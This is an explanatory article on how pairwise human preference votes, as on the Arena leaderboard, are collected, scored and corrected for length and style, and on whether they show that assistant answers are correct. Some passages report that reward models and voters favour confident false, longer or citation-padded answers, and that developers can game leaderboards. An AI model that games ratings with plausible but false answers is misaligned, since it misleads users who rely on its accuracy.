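# Pairwise human preference ratings as evidence that AI assistant answers are helpful and correct

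## How people compare two assistant answers, and what the result means

A pairwise preference rating is a person's judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The person, called a rater, may be a paid crowdworker, a volunteer on a website or a hired expert. Developers of AI assistants and public leaderboards both collect these ratings. The best-known leaderboard, Arena, reported more than 82 million votes by June 2026. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena.

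On the website Chatbot Arena, a voter sees two answers to the same prompt side by side, without the models' names, and has four buttons: one for each answer, one for a tie and one for "both are bad". *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the site, prints two answers to a user who asked for a list of things to do with a girlfriend in Lille, France. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave fifteen numbered suggestions, including the fine-arts museum, the old town, Charles de Gaulle's birthplace and a day trip to Bruges, and ended with a reminder to check opening times. Meta's Llama 2 also gave a numbered list, with several of the same museums, and added the Christmas market and a romantic dinner, for which it named a restaurant with a Michelin star. The paper treats the two lists as equally helpful, but that verdict came from another model, GPT-4-Turbo, not from a voter.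 These models are long obsolete, but *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) describes the same four buttons.

### Who judges, and what they can check

Companies that train assistants often pay crowdworkers to compare answers under written instructions. The company chooses the prompts, decides which answers to pair, and tells workers what "better" should mean. It can tell them to put truth above tone, but the instruction doesn't give them the knowledge to judge what is true. The company can also show the same pair to several workers and drop workers whose choices look random. Some annotation interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. A comparison tool from NVIDIA has five grades, from "strongly prefer A" through a tie to "strongly prefer B", and lets the annotator mark both outputs as bad or skip the pair.

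The drawback of this control is that a few people's tastes can strongly affect the results. Chiang and colleagues list a 2022 crowdworker dataset from the AI company Anthropic with 338,704 conversations, all in one language, from 143 people, or nearly 2,400 conversations per rater. By January 2024, their own site had gathered 243,329 conversations from about 90,000 users, fewer than three each.

Arena's raters are volunteers who write their own prompts. A user types a question, the site draws two models and shows both answers, and the user may keep chatting with both models until one seems better. Arena asks voters to decide which answer "best fits your needs" (*How It Works*). It deliberately gives them no further rubric, because Chiang and colleagues thought it too hard to hold so many different people to one grading standard, and comparing two answers is easier for a voter than marking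 each out of ten. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, people may vote as often as they like, but votes cast after they learn which models they are looking at do not count towards the ranking. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it goes on the leaderboard.

The volunteer's one advantage over every other kind of rater is knowing what they wanted when they asked. But nobody verifies that they read both answers, or that they could have spotted a mistake in either. Voting is also optional, so the data leave out everyone who read the answers and moved on. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. The mix has since shifted somewhat. In March 2026 the site began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and,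 according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, votes from these have also counted since May. Their prompts are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding.

Hired experts are a slower way to compare answers. To check the volunteers' votes, Chiang and colleagues gave 160 comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model to graduate students at Berkeley, without naming the models. The students were told to fact-check the answers with a search engine, and they took three to five minutes per comparison on average. Such experts can catch errors that a casual reader would miss, but they didn't write the prompts and have to guess what the users wanted.

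### Win rates and ties

The simplest summary of many votes is the win rate, the share of comparisons that one assistant wins against another. It depends on how votes without a winner are counted. Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons between assistants X and Y, X gets 400 votes, Y gets 300, 180 votes are for a tie and 120 are against both answers.

| Rule for counting | Sum | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|
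| Decisive votes only (votes that pick one answer) | 400 / 700 | 57.1% |
| A tie is half a win; rejections left out | 490 / 880 | 55.7% |
| A tie or a rejection is half a win | 550 / 1,000 | 55.0% |
| A tie is half a win; a rejection is a loss for both | 490 / 1,000 | 49.0% |

All four rules describe the same votes, and people have used each of them or something close to it. Arena's newer votes from one-model chats are all decisive, because the site discards those where the user skips. Fradkin and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side and keep rejections as a separate outcome. Older leaderboard code, which a participant in the forum thread *Human level representation?* quoted, gave each side half a point for a tie or a rejection. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a repackaging of Arena votes, a rejection scores zero, the same as a loss. Under that last rule, X appears to win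 less than half the time, although it got 100 more votes than Y, whose win rate is 39%. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without its tie rule. The preference margin avoids this problem by subtracting one half from the win rate among decisive votes. Here it gives X a margin of 7.1 percentage points, but it ignores the 300 people who didn't pick a winner.

Undecided votes are common enough to matter. In the English-language Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 that Fradkin and colleagues pooled, 34% went to the left-hand answer, 35% went to the right-hand one, 17% were ties and 15% rejected both. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports 1,291 valid votes from a smaller voting site that ran for four days at a conference and online. Of these, 1,003 were decisive, 159 were ties and 129 were rejections.

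A tie often means that both assistants could answer an easy question, and it is weak evidence that the two models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of Arena votes, in which draws made up 30 to 40% (a figure that probably includes rejections of both answers, since the paper's scheme has only three outcomes). If draws indicated equal ability, they should be more common between models with similar ratings, but they hardly were. Draws were more closely associated with the type of question. In a sample of 3,000 comparisons, which GPT-4.1 had graded for difficulty and subjectivity, draws were 37% more likely for the easiest prompts and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. Four rating systems also predicted later votes slightly better on average when they ignored draws. A tie can also mean that both answers were similarly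 weak, as Arena acknowledges, particularly where voters have no separate button for rejecting both.

### From votes to scores

A win rate belongs to one pair of models. A leaderboard with 100 models has 4,950 pairs, many of which will have met only a few times, and it still needs a single list. The method for getting from one to the other is much older than chatbots. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that a thing under judgment makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value, and that a person who compares two things picks whichever impression is stronger at that moment. How often people choose one over the other then shows how far apart the typical values lie. Ernst Zermelo solved a similar problem for chess tournaments in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that leaderboards use in 1952. It gives every competitor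 *i* a score s_i and sets

logit P(i beats j) = s_i − s_j

where the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Solving for the probability gives P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)). Take a model that leads another by 0.4. The odds in its favour are e^0.4, or about 1.49 to 1, which is a win rate of about 60%. With no gap the win rate is 50%, and a gap of 0.8 gives 69%.

In practice, a computer starts from the known votes and looks for the set of scores that would have made them most probable. Arena then converts these scores to a scale like that of chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a gap of 0.4 is about 70 points, and a 10-point lead corresponds to a win rate of just over 51%. Many headlines about a new top model are based on leads of about 10 points.

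The scores can be used to compare two models even if nobody has ever seen their answers side by side. If A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 0.4, the formula predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time. That prediction assumes that one number per model is enough, which *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) disputes for models whose answers resemble each other. The basic formula also doesn't account for ties. Arena has counted a tie as both a win and a loss, while *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* adds a separate term for ties and fits the votes better as a result.

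Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to zero and measure the rest from there. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee good answers. A model can rank first and still be wrong often, provided that its rivals are worse or that voters don't notice its errors. In 2026, Arena had automated search agents check more than 1.3 million factual claims from its text comparisons, and they found 87% of them to be true. At about five claims per answer, that is roughly two false claims for every three answers, averaged over all the models on the site.

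Voters can make an absolute judgment only by pressing the "both are bad" button, and a scoring rule that treats this vote as a tie discards that judgment. Fradkin and colleagues keep it by modeling voters as weighing each answer against the option of taking neither. Their fitted values therefore give some information about whether voters found an answer acceptable, as well as whether they preferred it to the other answer.

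### Rated helpfulness, correctness and usefulness

An answer the voter finds acceptable may still be false, or may not benefit them. People use the word "helpful" for three things that need separate names. Rated helpfulness is how good an answer seems to the person judging it at that moment, which is what the ratings record. Factual correctness is whether the answer's claims are true, judged against a reliable source or by someone able to check them. Usefulness is whether the answer leaves the person better off, judged by what they then achieve, decide or know.

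In the Lille example, an answer's rated helpfulness, correctness and actual usefulness can all differ. Suppose the voter likes the idea of a Michelin-starred dinner and votes for the answer that proposed it, but the city has no such restaurant. The answer is then rated helpful but contains a factual error. Whether it was useful depends on what the couple do next. If they travel across town for a table that does not exist, the answer harmed them. If they skip the dinner, follow the other suggestions and have a good weekend, it was useful despite the error. The rival list might be correct in every line and still be a poor guide if following it means visiting museums on the one day they are closed. The voter chooses before any of this happens, and nobody revises the vote afterwards.

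In its account of the fact-checking, Arena describes two cases where votes can differ from accuracy. An assistant that declines to answer makes no false claims, but voters dislike refusals. A long answer full of facts may look thorough and win the vote while containing errors that a shorter one would have avoided.

### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, a rating is reliable if the same comparison would get the same vote again, from the same rater or another. Arena's public data cannot show whether its votes are reliable because, as Fradkin and colleagues point out, each prompt gets only one vote. The closest substitute is the 2024 expert check, in which the two experts agreed with each other on 90% of the comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and on 79% of those between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. An expert and the original voter agreed on 73% to 83% of comparisons.

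The agreement rates that Chiang and colleagues call high are inflated because the contests were lopsided. Against Llama 2, voters favoured GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time and one of the experts did so 89.4% of the time. Two people who picked GPT-4-Turbo at those rates without reading the answers would agree on about 75% of comparisons (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). The voters and this expert agreed on 73%. The calculation ignores ties, which would change it slightly. Other pairings did clearly better than chance. For example, on the GPT-3.5-Turbo comparisons, the second expert agreed with the voters 83% of the time, while the same calculation gives 71%. The votes are therefore repeatable to some degree, but less than the raw percentages suggest, and these figures don't cover two current models of nearly equal strength.

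*RSI Arena* included attention checks in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of 102. This is good evidence that they were reading the answers, but weak evidence that they would vote the same way twice when both answers are plausible.

Unreliable individual votes can still produce a reliable ranking, because random errors mostly cancel over a few thousand votes. Errors in the same direction do not cancel, and they reduce validity, which is the extent to which the rating measures what someone claims it measures. If every rater always chose the longer answer, the votes would be perfectly reliable but would measure only length. Style control is meant to separate out this kind of influence by adding differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model.

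Whether votes are valid evidence depends on the claim they are used to support. Arena asks people which answer best fits their needs, so the votes are fairly direct evidence of what those people thought when they read the answers. A company that cites the same votes to show that its assistant gives correct medical information is making a different claim, and it needs evidence from someone who checked that information.

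### What the ratings are for

Ranking is the most visible use of the ratings. Developers also use them to train assistants, through a reward model, and to help decide what to release. Under Arena's policy, a developer may test several unreleased variants of a model on the site under anonymous labels and receive the results privately. The *FAQ* tells voters that their choices can influence "which models move forward".

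Developers use a reward model because people can't read every draft answer that an assistant produces in training. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The developer trains it on recorded pairs so that the answer people preferred tends to get the higher number, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula again, this time with a score for each answer instead of each model. The developer then trains the assistant further to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Arena has built a reward model from its own votes to rank new models within an hour, before enough people have voted. For models that came out after its training data ended in April 2026, Arena reports a correlation above 0.98 between that ranking and the one from live votes. This is a strong result for predicting votes, but the ranking reflects correctness or usefulness only as far as the votes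 do.

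## The view that users' choices are the best measure of helpfulness

The case for preference ratings starts with the difficulty of checking whether an assistant is helpful when most of what people ask has no list of right answers. Arena's founders and the teams at OpenAI and Anthropic that trained early assistants on crowdworkers' comparisons all responded to this difficulty by showing a person two answers and letting them choose.

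Much of the field has accepted this view. Arena's vote total has grown from about 3 million at the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) to more than 82 million. Other researchers have copied its design for narrower tasks. On the platform that *DSArena* (2026) describes, for example, people choose between two complete data-analysis reports. For AI agents, however, Arena has replaced votes with signals such as whether users mark a task as a success.

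### Why ask people to choose

The usual alternative is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Chiang and colleagues argue that for many complex tasks, establishing the right answer is "not only challenging but sometimes unattainable". Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of OpenAI customers' requests to its models, while the classification and question-answering tasks that benchmarks favoured made up about 18%. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Search Arena* that even in Arena's section for assistants with web search, only 19.3% of prompts were simple factual lookups. The others asked for things like recommendations, analysis and explanations.

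This argument works better for an answer as a whole than for its parts. There is no answer key for the best way to spend a weekend in Lille, but anyone can check individual facts in the answer, such as whether a museum opens on Tuesdays.

Users are well placed to judge answers to their own questions because, as Miroyan and colleagues write, "only the original user knows the hidden intent behind their prompt". OpenAI's contractors judged answers to other people's requests, and they marked the intent of 7.9% of the test prompts as unclear. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by having Anthropic's crowdworkers write the messages as well as judge the replies. The researchers expected human judgment to help most where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to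 formalize and automate". For example, most people can tell at once that a condolence letter sounds wrong, even if they can't write down the rule it breaks.

Choosing between answers is also easier than grading them, though how easy depends on the question. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged helpfulness separately from harmlessness agreed on helpfulness 69.00% of the time. When crowdworkers gave a single preference covering both, they agreed only 61.65% of the time. Arena also asks voters for a single overall preference.

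Fixed benchmarks also become less reliable over time, because their questions end up in the text that companies collect to train new models, and a model can then score well by recalling the answers. Arena's users type new prompts every day, which developers can't train on in advance. When Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts by subject, they found 600 clusters, the largest of which held only 1% of the total. But with such varied prompts, a model's overall score depends on the mix of subjects. With another model as the judge, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 on 97% of a sample of prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53% of those about films. New prompts also don't stop developers from gaming a leaderboard by learning what voters like.

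### Two early projects

The 2022 papers from OpenAI and Anthropic provided the first large-scale support for this view from general-purpose assistants. Newer models have replaced the ones in those papers, but developers still train reward models on people's comparisons.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test that checked, among other things, how well their rankings matched the researchers' own. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. OpenAI trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to train the assistant, InstructGPT. When contractors ranked answers for the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, unless one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful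 or harmless, and the stakes were low. In borderline cases, contractors were to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. The model had therefore learned more than the particular tastes of the people who trained it, although both groups came from the same two hiring platforms.

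Anthropic supervised its raters less closely. Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and chose which workers to keep based on the quality of their writing, not on whether their choices matched other people's. At one stage, about 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. The helpfulness dataset grew to about 118,000 comparisons. The team also hired professional writers to write ideal replies, and crowdworkers preferred the assistant's replies slightly more than half the time. Bai and colleagues advised caution about this result because many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions".

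### How often raters agree

Defenders of the ratings emphasize agreement rates because, if preferences were only whims, two people would pick the same answer no more often than chance. Since the expert check of 2024, three newer platforms have published their own rates. Miroyan and colleagues compared users' votes with the judgments of three experts on 100 samples from Search Arena. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) had two experts rejudge 470 sessions from a site they built, where voters can run the code that two models have written. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 102 researchers to compare answers to questions about the scientific literature. For a sample of 400 comparisons, a second researcher from a similar field judged the same pair. Researchers also rejudged some of their own pairs after at least two weeks.

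| Source | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors who supplied training data, with each other | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors who supplied none, with each other | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | about 63% |
| Chiang and colleagues | Experts and volunteer voters | 72.8% to 83.1% |
| Miroyan and colleagues | Experts and volunteer voters, ties left out | 68% |
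| Zhuo and colleagues | Each of two experts and the voters | 80.4% and 86.0% |
| Zhuo and colleagues | The two experts | 83.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two researchers in similar fields | 82% |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same researcher, at least two weeks later | 94% |

Chance also inflates these percentages, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Anthropic's 63% is the rate expected if researchers and crowdworkers shared a view on 26% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. By the same calculation, Search Arena's 68% corresponds to a shared view on 36% of pairs, and with only 100 samples the 68% could be off by nine points either way. The rates also aren't strictly comparable, since the studies treated ties differently and some paired a strong model with a weak one.

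Defenders attribute much of the disagreement to hard or open questions. Chiang and colleagues found that their two experts disagreed mostly over prompts with no single right answer. An earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), partly supports this. Its researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, 80% of the easiest, and 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion may often have revealed something that one of them had missed, although people also give way to colleagues.

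In SciArena, researchers contradicted their own earlier choices only a third as often as they contradicted each other (6% against 18%). This suggests that their disagreements aren't mainly due to carelessness, which would make the two rates about equal. Some researchers may have remembered their earlier choices, but this is still the best evidence here that a single vote can record a stable opinion, at least when an expert casts it.

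SciArena also takes votes from the wider research community, and three of its authors reviewed 150 of these, each taking a different 50. They couldn't assess 17 because they didn't know the subject. Of the other 133, they judged 98 (73.7%) clearly reasonable, 23 (17.3%) defensible but ambiguous, and 12 (9.0%) incorrect. A vote counted as incorrect if most reviewers would probably disagree with it, whether or not the chosen answer was false. The reviewers were grading votes already cast, which is a less strict test than choosing independently and comparing the results.

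### Why agreement is higher where raters can run the code

The experts on BigCodeArena agreed with the voters 12 to 18 percentage points more often than those on Search Arena did. Zhuo and colleagues argue that running a program makes the vote more reliable. People who only read a long piece of code often misjudge what it will do. In one example, a user asks for a gallery website, and both models write code that looks reasonable. When the code runs, one model's site shows a working grid of high-resolution images and the other's falls short. Two people who see this will probably vote the same way.

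Zhuo and colleagues' explanation remains untested on human raters, because they did not have people vote on the same code with and without running it. They did run that comparison on AI models, which had to predict the human votes, and most predicted better when they could see the programs' output. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 56.7% to 62.3% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 58.7% to 66.2%, although InternVL3-78B dropped from 57.3% to 46.8%. Better models have since replaced all three, but the gains suggest that voters were responding partly to what the programs visibly did.

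Who the raters were may matter as much. Besides the public, BigCodeArena relied on 15 volunteer experts who were given written guidelines. Twelve of them had at least three years' experience in Python. BigCodeArena's ranking also left out conversations with a single exchange and those where nobody ran the code. Raters with similar training may agree even without running anything. SciArena's researchers agreed 82% of the time, whereas Search Arena's experts had to guess what strangers wanted.

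A program that crashes gives the voter evidence beyond the answer's wording, whereas a voter reading a paragraph about tax law would have to look something up to get such evidence. But running a program reveals only the faults that the voter happens to trigger. For example, a login page can look perfect and still store passwords insecurely.

### Shared judgments and true ones

The main objection to all these figures is that agreement shows only that people judge alike, and people can be wrong in the same way. In a test item written by Anthropic's researchers, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a Google search. In the other, it confidently explains that there are 270 electors in all and that a candidate needs at least 250 of them. (The real numbers are 538 and 270.) Anthropic's reward model, trained on crowdworkers'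 choices, scored the false answer much higher, though Bai and colleagues note that it had been trained only on text written by models, which may explain its error on this human-written item. Raters who don't know the numbers could easily make the same choice, and the more of them there are, the higher the agreement will be. Users who know what they wanted can still choose a false answer, because people usually ask a question when they don't know the answer.

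Chiang and colleagues have a partial reply, because their experts looked facts up before choosing and still sided with the voters in most cases. This means the voters' choices did not just reflect an illusion shared by casual readers. But the experts also gave an overall preference rather than a judgment of accuracy, and the lopsided contests inflated the agreement. Chiang and colleagues also acknowledge that experts agreed with voters 5 to 10 percentage points less often than with each other, mostly because voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. In the comparisons with GPT-3.5-Turbo, however, one expert agreed with the voters more often than with the other expert.

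Early training results also support this view. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness separately from preference. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. So the model that raters preferred was also more accurate, even though OpenAI had told contractors to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data. The ratings don't explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI had also trained InstructGPT on example answers written by people, and GPT-3 left a lot of room for improvement. Bai and colleagues doubted that the benefit would last: "once model errors become sufficiently subtle, they will no longer be penalized appropriately".

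That warning comes from people who built an assistant on preference ratings, and others who rely on the method are also careful about correctness. Miroyan and colleagues treat the preferred answer as closer to what the user wanted, not necessarily as correct. Their voters favoured answers with more citations even when the cited pages were irrelevant. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned their model with the preferences of a particular group, and don't claim that this group is the right one to ask. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often chose answers with web links that didn't work. The researchers thought other methods might be better for making a model honest.

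The view is therefore a claim about rated helpfulness. It holds that where no answer key exists, the asker's choice is the best available evidence of which answer seems to suit them when they read it. People often take the results to show more than that. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes Arena's leaderboard as "widely cited as a measure of LLM quality", and most people would expect a measure of quality to include whether the answers are true.

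## The view that ratings are usable once known biases are corrected

Many people who work with preference ratings consider them usable, while accepting that raters favour long answers, sometimes click carelessly and often disagree. In their view, if someone can work out which way an error pushes the votes, and roughly how far, they can subtract it or collect the votes differently. Arena has taken this approach since 2024, as have many researchers who hire crowdworkers. Some of these corrections work much better than others.

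### Length and formatting

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with much larger ones, and users wondered why it ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, suspected that some models were winning partly on presentation. Its remedy was style control, which adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

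logit P(i beats j) = s_i − s_j + b·z

Here z is the list of differences in style between the two answers, b is the list of weights, one for each feature, and b·z is the sum of each difference times its weight. The four features in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) were length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. LMSYS divided each difference by the two answers' combined total for that feature. A difference of 20 tokens therefore becomes 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60), but 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020).

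A computer estimates the scores and the weights at the same time. It can separate them because the same model writes the longer answer in some comparisons and the shorter one in others. If models win more often than usual when their answer is longer, the computer counts the extra wins toward the weight for length, not toward the models' scores.

Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. LMSYS put the features on a common scale. If that scale is the usual one, in standard deviations, then an answer one standard deviation longer than its equally strong rival would win about 56% of the time. These were some of the changes in rank, with ties sharing a place:

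| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

These models are long obsolete, but the method is still used. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load. When Arena began turning one-model chats into comparisons, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena added a term to correct for each bias in May 2026.

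The correction for position is the easiest to defend. An answer is no better for being on the left, so subtracting that advantage can't remove any quality. Length is different, because a longer answer may contain more information. The weight on one feature can also include the effect of another. When LMSYS's formula included only formatting, lists had a weight of 0.111, which fell to 0.031 once length was added, so much of the apparent preference for lists was really a preference for longer answers. The weight on length may likewise include the effect of something LMSYS didn't measure, such as a fuller explanation. LMSYS acknowledged this and gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. If a model's answers are long because they contain more substance, style control will score the model too low.

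Tone raises the same problem. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used an AI model to sort answers by tone, and the "very positive" ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for tone and emoji as well as formatting lowered Grok-3's rank and raised Claude 3.7's. But "very negative" answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the assistant to make fun of them, which made the insults part of the content they requested.

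An experiment with lawyers shows how hard it is to separate length from content. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 51 practising lawyers documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 legal tasks, under instructions meant to produce "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" versions. The lawyers preferred the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time, but the better versions also tended to be longer. The researchers then regenerated the weaker documents to make them the longer ones, and had lawyers judge 300 of the new pairs.

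Yang and colleagues' calculation assumes that being longer helps the better document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, the original pairs show Q + L and the reversed pairs show Q − L, so half the difference between the two results is L. About 66% of the lawyers' original preference, measured from the 50% expected by chance, was associated with length. Since that is more than half, the calculation implies that the lawyers tended to choose the weaker document when it was longer. Yang and colleagues don't call the whole effect a bias, because a document rewritten to be longer may also cover more exceptions and details, which lawyers have good reason to value.

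Extra length seems to be less useful in medical answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the clinical answers raters preferred were systematically longer, but that preference was associated with lower scores on the criteria that matter most for safety. The effect of length on preference also varies by type of question. On Arena's search section, Miroyan and colleagues found a length weight of 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for simple factual lookups. A single weight for all prompts will therefore overcorrect some and undercorrect others. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected preferences differently in search than in ordinary chat, and made the uncorrected ranking the default for search again while it studied the difference.

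### Asking several questions instead of one

Researchers can also ask raters directly, rather than use style control to infer afterwards why they voted as they did. The rating guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset for training reward models, include a separate five-point scale for length, from succinct to verbose. A long answer counts as verbose whether the length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail", so this scale, like style control, can't separate padding from substance. Raters would have to answer other questions to make that distinction.

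Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, tried this on answers written from search results. For each of 65 topics they had six answers of about 250 words, three by people and three by GPT-4o, as a bulleted list, an essay and a news article. They made 1,352 pairs, and five crowdworkers judged each pair on seven questions, which gives 47,320 judgments. Workers said which answer

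- better answers the query
- is easier to follow
- has a more consistent writing style
- looks at more aspects of the topic
- explains things in more detail
- is clearer about how different views fit together
- is better overall.

Correlations between the workers' answers to different questions ranged from 0.18 to 0.57, where 1 would mean that two questions always gave the same result, so the workers were not just repeating their overall verdict seven times. The AI's answers scored higher overall than the human-written ones, 4.2 against 2.8 on a scale of 1 to 6. Only the separate questions showed that the AI's lead in breadth and detail was not statistically significant, and that bulleted lists did especially well on being easy to follow.

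None of the seven questions is about whether an answer is true. The researchers call the first one "topical correctness", but it covers whether the answer addresses the query. They left out factual correctness because judging it requires comparing the answer closely with its sources. The workers didn't have time for that. They took an average of 25 minutes to rate 15 pairs, or 100 seconds per pair, and someone who reads 300 words a minute would need all of that time just to read the two answers.

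*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) includes correctness among the 12 qualities it uses to compare worked solutions to maths and logic problems. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4 on arithmetic and on not contradicting itself, although GPT-4 was generally the stronger model. But most of the scores for each quality came from AI judges, which can also get the maths wrong, and the models compared are from 2023.

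There is also some evidence against dividing an overall judgement into separate parts. Yang and colleagues had the same lawyers score other documents one at a time against detailed checklists written by legal experts. The better version got the higher checklist score only 54.2% of the time, whereas direct comparisons favoured it 66.9% of the time. Scoring took a median of 4.7 minutes per document, compared with 1.9 minutes per pair for direct comparison. When the researchers compared documents of different quality on a single checklist item, about three-quarters of the results were ties. These results favour comparing documents over scoring them individually, though the preference for length accounts for part of the gap. The results don't count against Gienapp and colleagues' method, in which workers always compared two answers, even on the narrow questions. When other workers scored single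 answers on the same seven qualities, they agreed with one another much less.

### Careless raters and raters who copy from AI

A company that knows the right answer to some comparisons can mix them in and see which raters get them wrong. Most preference questions have no known right answer, so researchers look at how consistent raters' choices are with one another. Gienapp and colleagues used a program that estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of everyone's answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement rose from 0.19 to 0.41 after they dropped roughly the quarter of workers with the lowest estimates.

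Some of that rise is automatic, since removing people who disagree with the others always raises agreement. Workers also had no clear majority on most questions for about a fifth of the pairs. Three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs and hardly agreed either, so the disagreement came mostly from the answers being too alike.

Raters who paste the question into a chatbot and submit its choice are harder to catch. They may agree with each other almost perfectly, and so look like the best workers on the project. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite an estimate that up to 40% of workers on one platform had used AI for a summarising task. They propose a way to detect such copying without an answer key:

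1. The company has an AI model judge the same comparisons as the raters.
2. It sorts the comparisons into piles by the model's choice, for example one pile where the model chose answer A and another where it chose B.
3. Within a pile, it takes one rater's choice on a comparison and checks it against another rater's choice on the same comparison. A match earns a point.
4. It then checks the first rater's choice against the other rater's choice on a different comparison from the same pile. A match there loses a point.
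5. It repeats this many times, averages the points and looks closely at the raters with the lowest scores.

Suppose that careful raters choose A on 70% of the comparisons in the A pile, and that two of them make the same choice on the same comparison 80% of the time. On two different comparisons, their choices will match 58% of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A careful rater therefore scores 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. A copier who chooses A throughout the pile matches a careful rater 70% of the time on the same comparison and also 70% of the time on a different one, and scores zero. Two copiers match 100% of the time either way, which is again zero. So does someone who clicks at random. The method rewards only the agreement that the AI's choice can't explain. (With more than two possible ratings, the company must first learn from the data which pairs of ratings count as a match.)

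A chatbot may choose differently when asked twice, so raters who copy it can score slightly above zero. Zhang and colleagues found that human raters still had more in common with each other than copiers did, as long as the company used the same model as the copiers. A company that doesn't know which model they used can try several and keep each rater's lowest score. The method can fail when a rater forms an honest opinion and then blends it with the AI's.

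To test the method, the researchers took 10,461 real comparisons of AI answers and replaced some of the raters with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common rating. Given a random pair of one real rater and one cheater, the method scored the real rater higher 85% of the time on average, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods. Despite this improvement, a company that dismissed everyone with a low score would still dismiss some honest people. The researchers also counted every original rater as honest, which may not be true.

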